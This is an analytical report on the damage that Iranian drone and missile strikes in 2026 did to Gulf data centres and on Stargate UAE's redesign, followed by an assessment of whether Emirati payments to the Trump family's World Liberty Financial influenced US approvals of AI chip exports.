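On 1 March, the day after the war began, objects struck an Emirati data centre of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, "creating sparks and fire", according to a company notice quoted by 404 Media. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, The National (2026) reported. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility. It said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

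AWS divides its Emirati data centres into three "availability zones" with separate power supplies, so that customers who use more than one can keep operating if one fails. The attack took two of the three zones offline for more than 24 hours. It disrupted banks, payment processors and ride-hailing services across the Gulf, and AWS waived its March charges in the region, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

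AWS warned within days of the strikes that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had by then resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy, but some in both countries lost data permanently. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that separate zones offer limited protection when an attacker destroys several sites in the same region.

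### Why a data centre is fragile

A drone can shut down a data centre by damaging its power or cooling equipment, without hitting the chips. A GB300 rack turns about 140 kilowatts of electricity into heat, which the cooling liquid must continuously carry away. If the cooling failed, the water in a rack loop holding 100 litres would warm by about 20°C in a minute, and the chips would soon shut themselves down. Much of the equipment that prevents this, including chillers, generators and transformers, stands outdoors or on the roof because it needs air. A large transformer can take two years or more to replace.

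In the Amazon attacks, the drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to put out fires did more damage. At the first site, the fire department shut off the backup generators as well as the mains, so the generators could not keep the data centre running, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

Iran could also attack a data centre's energy supply and communications links. The Abu Dhabi campus will reportedly run on gas turbines at first, and in April debris from intercepted missiles damaged gas facilities at Habshan, one of the emirate's main gas-processing centres. That month, drones also struck a building of the phone operator du in Fujairah, where several of the undersea cables linking the UAE to other countries come ashore. Without those cables, the campus could not serve customers abroad.

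The data on an AI cluster is easier to replace than the data on a bank's servers. OpenAI can keep copies of its models in the United States, and engineers save the progress of a training run at regular intervals. A strike would mainly destroy hardware and delay work. On Epoch AI's estimates, a full 100-megawatt building at the campus would be worth about $3.8 billion. G42's whole chip allowance would need only 68 megawatts. If a strike destroyed those chips, G42 could import replacements without a licence until April 2027, but it would have to wait for Nvidia to supply them.

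### Iran's threat to Stargate UAE

Around the end of March the IRGC named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets". The list included Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, all partners in Stargate UAE, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which the city's media office denied.

The next day Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video that showed satellite images of Stargate UAE and threatened its "complete and utter annihilation". The Next Web reported that Iran had threatened to attack if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat was more than rhetoric because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centres.

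Iran also seems to have known where the campus was. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the video's map showed the right location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Reuters described the site as not publicly known, but satellites had photographed the two half-built buildings by November 2025, so secrecy was unlikely to protect them for long. The base's air defences may give the campus some protection, but the base is also one of Iran's regular targets, and missiles that miss it or debris from interceptions could land on the campus.

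A ceasefire began on 8 April. Iran does not appear to have hit the campus before or since.

### The war from the ceasefire to December 2026

The ceasefire reduced the fighting but did not end it. Iran attacked the UAE again on 4 May, and the United States struck Iran on 7 May, the day before Ambassador Al Otaiba announced the chips. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war, but within weeks they were exchanging strikes. On 28 June an American official said they had agreed to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026).

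In July Iran announced that it had fired missiles at two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to both, Al Eqtisadiah reported. This is the most worrying episode for the Abu Dhabi campus because it shows that Iran was still willing to attack data centres three months after the ceasefire, and with missiles, which are harder to stop than drones. Pavithran reported in *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats* that Emirati air defences were also active that month.

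Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that the two major diplomatic efforts by August had produced only temporary pauses. On 31 August the UAE intercepted an Iranian drone over its waters after a month's lull, according to Naharnet's *UAE says it intercepted Iranian drone over its territorial waters* (2026).

Prospects looked better in early November, when President Trump told CNN that new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). But on 17 November Bahrain intercepted several Iranian aerial attacks (Emirates 24|7, 2026, *Bahrain intercepts and destroys several Iranian aerial attacks*). By early December the talks had stalled, the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than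 in the spring. On 6 December a projectile hit a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan, on the UAE's east coast (ABC News, 2026, *Iran live updates*).

### How the war affected supplies

The chips were probably among the easier goods to bring in. A rack is worth millions of dollars and weighs up to two tons, so its supplier can afford to fly it. At an illustrative rate of $10 a kilogram, the flight would cost about $20,000, and even tripling the rate would add little to the rack's price. A lack of flights would be a bigger problem. Drones hit Dubai International Airport several times in March, and the authorities briefly suspended flights.

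The war threatened the construction of data centres more than the delivery of chips, because transformers, chillers and other heavy equipment usually come by sea. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow entrance to the Gulf, and the UAE's two largest container ports are inside the Gulf. Ships can unload instead at Fujairah or Khor Fakkan, outside the strait, and trucks can take the cargo across the country, but Iran repeatedly attacked Fujairah too. In March, Jacob Helberg of the State Department called the closure a lesson in what happens when "chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports" become a battlefield, The National reported.

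**Insurance** also costs more for buildings than for cargo. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover, which insurers can reprice or withdraw. A rack in transit needs this cover for only a few days, but a data centre needs it every year. If the first stage of Stargate UAE were insured for its estimated $7.6 billion, each percentage point of premium would cost $76 million a year.

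The war could also affect the chip supply through **helium**, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers and find leaks in their equipment. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium and ships it through the strait, so a long closure could raise costs at chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The closure probably came too late to affect the first batch. Making an advanced chip and building it into a rack takes several months, so work on chips delivered by early May had almost certainly started before the war.

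Iranian strikes also damaged an aluminium smelter in Abu Dhabi, and its owner expected restoring production to take up to a year. Data centre builders use aluminium in cables and cooling equipment, but they can import it.

Staff may have been harder to replace. The UAE relies heavily on foreign workers, and some left during the attacks, while companies tried to evacuate others. Installing liquid-cooled racks takes specialists, so their absence could delay a data centre even after the hardware had arrived.

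There is no public evidence that any of this delayed the first shipment. Essaid's article on the shipment mentions supply-chain disruption but does not say that the chips were late. G42's January forecast implied that they would ship by late March, and they may have arrived on time. If they arrived just before the ambassador spoke on 8 May, they were about six weeks late, and the war, the licence conditions and Nvidia's queue of customers are all plausible reasons.

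### The redesign of the campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September Reuters described the results, citing six unnamed people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the 10-square-mile campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. The first phase would continue in Abu Dhabi, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

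The authorities were considering building some of the later sites underground. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the northern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. The designers were also adding jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles, and would probably use blast-resistant concrete and extra backup systems for power and cooling.

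G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. This is consistent with what the six sources said, because the first phase could be on course while officials redesign the rest. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

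Air defences alone will not be enough. By 2 March, the third day of the war, the UAE's defence ministry had detected 689 drones and intercepted 645, or almost 94 per cent, but 44 got past. If Iran sent 20 drones at one data centre and each had the same chance of getting through, there would be about a 73 per cent chance of at least one arriving. Interceptors at the site that stopped nine in ten of the remaining drones would reduce that to about 12 per cent. These figures are only a guide, since a group of drones can overwhelm a defence that copes well with them one at a time.

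Blast-resistant concrete can protect the racks from debris, near misses and perhaps a small drone, but it is unlikely to stop a direct hit by a ballistic missile. The backup power and cooling may be just as valuable, because power and cooling are the parts of a data centre that fail most easily.

Putting a data centre underground protects its computers much better than its cooling. A 200-megawatt data centre inside a mountain still produces 200 megawatts of heat, and the equipment that releases it has to be at the surface. Ras Al Khaimah is also about 100 kilometres from the Iranian coast, compared with roughly 250 for Abu Dhabi. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would cover the shorter distance in just over half an hour, so defenders would have less time to respond. The mountains are therefore a better place for a small military data centre than for most of the campus.

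### What dispersal costs

Dispersal hardly affects AI services such as chatbots. A single rack or small group of racks can answer a user's question without exchanging data with other sites. A signal takes only about 2.5 milliseconds to travel 250 kilometres through fibre and back, which no user would notice. But the operator has to keep a copy of the model at each site, which gives thieves more places to steal it.

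Training one large model across several sites is much harder. In a common method, engineers give each group of GPUs a copy of the model and a different share of the training data. In each step, every group calculates how the model's weights should change, and the groups must combine their results before any of them can start the next step.

For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, those changes add up to 2 terabytes. Nvidia's links inside a GB300 rack can move 130 terabytes a second in total. A one-terabit-per-second connection between two cities would take 16 seconds to send 2 terabytes one way. If the computing for each step took ten seconds, the GPUs could spend more time idle than computing.

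Engineers can reduce the delay. A connection of 20 terabits a second would cut the 16 seconds to less than one, and the UAE is small enough for dedicated fibre between its sites. The GPUs can also share results less often. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that their method, DiLoCo, could train small language models with about 500 times less communication and no loss of quality. Google also trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres that year. Training across dispersed sites is therefore possible, but more complicated and expensive.

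The penalty depends on the size of the sites. The table divides the planned 5 gigawatts in several ways, assuming GB300 racks throughout.

| Layout | GPUs per site | Share of capacity lost if one site fails |
|---|---|---|
| One campus of 5 GW | 2.6 million | 100% |
| Five sites of 1 GW | 510,000 | 20% |
| 25 sites of 200 MW | 100,000 | 4% |
| 50 sites of 100 MW | 51,000 | 2% |

If there were five sites, each would have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, so a company could train a very large model at one of them. The largest training runs would have to span several sites if there were 50, but a strike on one would remove very little of the total computing power. A few large sites would probably be the best compromise if the UAE wants to train leading models. If it mainly wants to serve users, which the partners emphasised when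 they launched Stargate UAE, it can spread the chips more widely.

Every extra site also needs its own grid connection, guards and air defences. G42 would have to repeat its security controls for American chips at each one, and US officials would have more places to inspect. A single campus is easier to defend and inspect, but a fault in its shared power supply could shut it all down.

Spreading data centres across the UAE does not protect them against a long campaign either. Iran has hit targets across the country, and Amazon's data centres were already in separate zones when the drones struck two of them. The safest backup for data is a copy abroad, which is a problem for customers who chose an Emirati data centre to keep their data in the country. Estonia found one solution by storing copies of important government records in Luxembourg, with a treaty that keeps them under Estonian control.

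### Rising demand or a lost safe haven

Executives who sell AI systems in the Gulf say the war has helped their case. Asked whether it was slowing investment, Marc Domenech of Nvidia told Essaid, "I think it's the opposite." Eric Leandri, the chief executive of Aleria, said his company had first thought of building one centre but now had to spread its systems out, "especially for security reasons". He estimated that about 30 per cent of customers' work needs sovereign AI. Paul Bloch, a co-founder of the data company DDN, said several sites would back one another up if an attack destroyed one.

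Their argument is sound for customers who can't move abroad. An Emirati hospital or ministry that must keep its data in the country has good reason to pay for a second site after what happened to Amazon. Nvidia could then sell more hardware, because two sites that can replace each other need more chips than one. But the executives profit from this demand, which covers only part of what the UAE wants to build. The campus is also meant to serve foreign customers, who can choose a data centre in India or Europe instead.

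The pessimists are thinking of those customers. Daniel Benaim of the Middle East Institute, a former US diplomat responsible for the Gulf, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for countries that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. The Next Web quoted an analyst who asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. That exaggerates the danger, because one drone could not destroy a campus of many buildings, and Iran's long-range drones probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. But Amazon's experience shows that a cheap drone can still close a building for months.

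Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, expects Western cloud companies to spread their data centres across more countries as a precaution. He told Bloomberg, in the story Al Eqtisadiah published, that the Gulf's projects could become high-tech property without servers if those companies don't make long-term commitments.

### What investors and companies have done

So far, few companies have publicly left, but some have become more cautious. Jacopo Piccelli, a managing director at FTI Capital Advisors who advises data centre operators in the region, told Bloomberg that the war had not deterred local investors. According to Al Eqtisadiah, some international investors were continuing much as before, while others preferred to wait. One large private equity group was looking to buy Gulf data centres now and sell them later at a higher price.

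Khazna, the G42-backed developer of the campus, said it had seen no drop in customers' demand or confidence. Nvidia said in October that its plans had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Neither statement is much evidence about new commitments, since both companies would want to reassure customers.

G42 is building and financing Stargate UAE, which makes it easier for the American partners to stay. If a missile destroyed a building, the Emirati side would probably pay for most of the lost hardware, while OpenAI would lose capacity it had planned to use. Abu Dhabi is also rich enough to carry risks that private insurers refuse. The Next Web reported in April that insurers and lenders were reassessing the region's risks, but no insurer appears to have said publicly whether it covers the campus, or at what price.

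OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the brand from newer projects. The Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly also stopped using the name for its first phase. The war may not be the reason, since OpenAI was dropping the brand elsewhere, though a less famous name might make the site a less attractive target.

The cloud companies have kept investing in Saudi Arabia, which Iran has also attacked. Microsoft said its new Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026. Amazon plans up to 50 megawatts of capacity in an AI zone there by 2028. At Stargate UAE's estimated cost per megawatt, the full 50 megawatts would cost about $1.9 billion, less than 1 per cent of the $220 billion Amazon committed to capital spending in 2026.

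Amazon has been telling customers to leave its damaged sites in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Amazon said in September that it was working to replace the equipment it had lost there and in Bahrain, and promised an update "in the coming months", Haranas reported. It gave no date for restoring its services.

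## Whether Emirati money influenced the approvals

A firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, bought almost half of a Trump family company four months before the administration offered the UAE large numbers of advanced chips. Nobody has shown publicly that the money influenced the approvals. As of early December 2026, no court, inspector general or congressional committee appears to have found wrongdoing. The suspicion of influence is weakest for G42's November 2025 allowance, because a Saudi company received the same allowance on the same day. The July 2026 rule is harder to explain, because BIS singled out an Emirati firm that had done business with the Trump family's company and gave no reason.

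### The allegation

On 23 June 2026 Elizabeth Warren and four other senior Senate Democrats asked five Republican chairmen to hold hearings on whether Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, had influenced the administration. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wrote that the investment "appears to be paying off" and cited the chips, an arms sale and a stake in TikTok.

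Other critics treat the exchange as a fact. Senate Foreign Relations Democrats called the family's dealings "a pay-to-play scheme". *How Trump's $500 Million UAE Crypto Deal Trades U.S. National Security*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, also presents the chips as one side of a trade. The public evidence justifies the senators' question, but it does not yet show that an exchange took place. The allegation concerns private business with the president's family, not the UAE's public pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

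### The sale of 49 per cent

Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a property developer, and Witkoff's sons. That November Trump chose Witkoff as special envoy to the Middle East. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, a firm called Aryam Investment 1 agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty. Eric Trump signed the agreement, and World Liberty had no product on the market, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026).

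Aryam was to pay half the price up front. About $187 million of that reportedly went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs. The price valued the whole company at just over $1 billion.

The sale also brought three executives of G42, the chip buyer, into World Liberty, the president's family business. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined the board, and the third executive became chief strategic adviser, as Senate Banking Democrats noted. When Fortune asked Eric Trump in May 2025 whether G42 was an investor, he declined to say who the investors were (Fortune, 2026).

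The Wall Street Journal revealed the stake on 31 January 2026, a year after the signing and ten weeks after Washington approved G42's chips. World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, then confirmed to the New York Times that the sale had taken place, according to EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture*.

Forbes argued that the deal made no financial sense for the Emiratis. If so, they may have been paying for goodwill. They may also have bet that a president's name would attract customers. An inflated price would suggest that the buyers wanted something besides profit, but not that the administration gave it to them.

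### The stablecoin transaction

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money. World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, is worth one dollar. The issuer typically invests the dollars it receives in safe assets such as short-term government debt and keeps the interest.

In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon's investment company, MGX, announced a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 1 May World Liberty's founders disclosed that MGX would pay in USD1. The value of USD1 in circulation rose from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion.

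The $2 billion paid for a share of Binance and did not go to the Trump family. World Liberty earned the interest on the dollars backing the tokens. Senate Banking Democrats cited a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 per cent yield would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. This income would last only while someone held the tokens, and Binance still had them in July 2025. Binance had its own reason to stay on good terms with the president, who pardoned its founder, Changpeng Zhao, that October.

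Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, has said MGX chose to use USD1. Sheikh Tahnoon's side had a commercial motive for that choice, because Aryam already owned 49 per cent of World Liberty. If Aryam shared in the interest in proportion to its stake, it would have received about $39 million a year, more than the Trumps. The transaction is therefore weaker evidence of a gift than the $2 billion figure suggests, but it still made part of the Trump family's income depend on an Emirati decision.

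### What the dates can show

| Date | Business with World Liberty | Decision on chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49 per cent | |
| 12 March 2025 | MGX announces its Binance investment | |
| 31 March 2025 | | A Treasury-led committee clears G42's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty discloses that MGX will pay in USD1 | |
| 13 May 2025 | | The administration drops the AI Diffusion Rule |
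| 15 May 2025 | | The two governments agree on their framework |
| 19 November 2025 | | The Commerce Department approves chips for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain |
| 31 January 2026 | The press reveals Aryam's stake | |
| 10 July 2026 | | BIS lifts the licence requirement for G42 and promises MGX favourable review |

The order of events is consistent with influence, because the money came first. The two weeks between the stablecoin announcement and the framework look especially suspicious. But the administration made so many decisions favorable to the UAE that a payment at almost any time would have come shortly before one. Ending the Diffusion Rule also freed more than a hundred other countries from chip limits, and Nvidia had lobbied hard against the rule.

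For Emirati money to have influenced the approvals, officials must also have known about it. The public did not know about Aryam's stake until 2026, so the officials who handled G42's licence may not have known either, but the use of USD1 was public before the framework. Witkoff's position is the most awkward, because he advocated chip exports to the UAE while his family's company was doing business with Sheikh Tahnoon. Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin raised this in a letter to inspectors general, according to CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*.

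G42's long wait is evidence that money did not simply buy its approval. The approval came ten months after the sale and two months after Microsoft got licences for the UAE, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly held out for Emirati investment. A payment could still have helped to secure the generous framework in May, even if it did not speed up the licence.

### The Senate minority report

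Warren's staff on the Banking Committee set out the case most fully in *American National Security FOR SALE*, which lists ten actions since March 2025 that benefited the UAE and concludes that they "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Five concern AI chips or their makers. The others include a $1.4 billion arms sale, a faster review process for foreign investors and the end of a government lawsuit against Binance.

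This is a partisan document based on news reports and public releases, not on subpoenaed records or sworn testimony. The staff counted the administration's decisions that helped the UAE but not those that went against it, such as withholding G42's licence for months. Their tenth item is a G42 press release about its own monitoring system, not a decision by the administration. The summary also mentions "overturned convictions" of UAE-based crypto companies, but the list contains only a dropped civil lawsuit and the pardon of one man.

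These faults make the list of ten a poor measure of how much the UAE received for its money, if it received anything. They do not affect the central facts, since World Liberty has confirmed the sale.

### The replies

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the White House answered that the president's assets "are in a trust managed by his children" and that there were no conflicts of interest. Trump has said he did not know about the sale when it was signed, according to The Defiant. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that World Liberty and the White House were still denying any conflict in late November. The Emirati government does not appear to have answered the allegation publicly.

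The trust is a weak defence because one of the children, Eric Trump, signed the sale, and the president can benefit from assets he does not manage. A July 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites a Bloomberg report that put Trump's crypto "haul" at $1.4 billion. Trump's denial is more relevant, but it covers only what he knew at the signing, not what he knew four months later in Abu Dhabi.

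Jacob Helberg of the State Department instead told Congress that the United States wants to export chips in any case. This fits the administration's general policy of selling American AI systems to friendly countries. That policy explains why Washington would sell chips to the UAE, but not why it would agree to these quantities and conditions.

### The comparison with Humain

If the administration wanted to export chips regardless of Emirati money, it would likely have treated similar buyers alike. In November 2025, it gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance as G42, under the same kind of security conditions, though no Saudi investor is publicly known to have bought a large stake in World Liberty. A stake was therefore probably not necessary for approval, and the Emirati stake did not get G42 a larger allowance.

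But Saudi Arabia is an imperfect comparison because it also has financial ties to the president's family. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, after Trump's first term. Dar Global, a developer with a Saudi parent company, pays to use the Trump name on buildings. *Trump's administration keeps rewarding his foreign business partners*, by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, argues that the administration's favours to such partners form a pattern. Washington may also have given the two countries equal allowances to avoid offending either, whatever its reason for approving the first.

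The Biden administration, which had no ties to World Liberty, had been prepared under its AI Diffusion Rule to let G42 have more than three times the computing power of its November allowance, though on stricter terms. The May 2025 framework is harder to explain by comparison with Biden's policy, because G42's reported share over several years was much larger than the Biden limit.

BIS began treating the UAE and Saudi Arabia differently in July 2026, when it let G42 import chips without a licence but apparently did not do the same for Humain. It gave plausible public reasons for favouring the UAE, including the country's help in the Iran war, but did not explain why it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, the company that had used USD1. Warren criticised the decision and called for Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

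The promise to MGX most needs an explanation, though the benefit is modest because MGX must still apply for licences. Even G42, which has closer links to World Liberty's board, got only a temporary exemption, so neither company seems to have received unlimited favour.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

The New York Times investigated the chip and stablecoin deals in September 2025. It found no evidence of an explicit exchange, according to CryptoSlate, but it showed that the deals overlapped in previously unknown ways. The investigation came four months before the press revealed Aryam's stake, so it does not establish whether the larger payment to the family influenced the approvals. Warren and Slotkin responded to the investigation by asking for their inspector general inquiry, and no findings appear to have followed.

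Democrats requested Senate hearings in June, but these depend on Republican chairmen, and none on this subject appears to have taken place. *Lutnick will testify after Tim Scott's subpoena threat, White House says* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Lutnick has agreed to appear before the Banking Committee. The planned subject is how Nvidia technology reached China, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (The National, 2026). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, could still ask about the UAE.

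On 22 October 2026 J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued Trump, World Liberty, its holding company and Witkoff in federal court on Circle's behalf. Greenberg claims that the two Emirati transactions broke the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars federal officeholders from accepting payments from foreign states without the consent of Congress. World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses*, published in November by the advocacy group CREW, concludes that the president is violating the clause, though this is not a court ruling.

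Greenberg could win without proving that the money influenced any chip decision, because the clause forbids the payment itself. The timing could be an obstacle, since Trump was not yet in office when Aryam signed. The court would also have to decide whether Aryam's money counts as coming from a foreign state. Similar suits from Trump's first term ended in 2021 without a final ruling on what the clause forbids.

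### The evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful records would be messages about chips between Sheikh Tahnoon's staff, Witkoff and the White House from late 2024 to May 2025. A message tying the chips to World Liberty would come close to proving the allegation, while a complete set of records with no such link would count heavily against it. The sale contract and bank records would show when the second $250 million was due and who received it. Sworn testimony could establish when Trump learned of the sale.

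The official explanation could be checked against the Commerce Department's files. If the reviewing departments held the G42 and Humain applications to the same standards and recommended approving both, the money probably made no difference to the November decision. If political appointees overruled them only for G42, the suspicion that it did would be much stronger. Drafts of the July rule should show who added the sentence about MGX and why.

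Senate committees could subpoena most of these records, and inspectors general could obtain many of the government's own. Greenberg's lawyers could also demand documents from World Liberty if the judge lets the case proceed.
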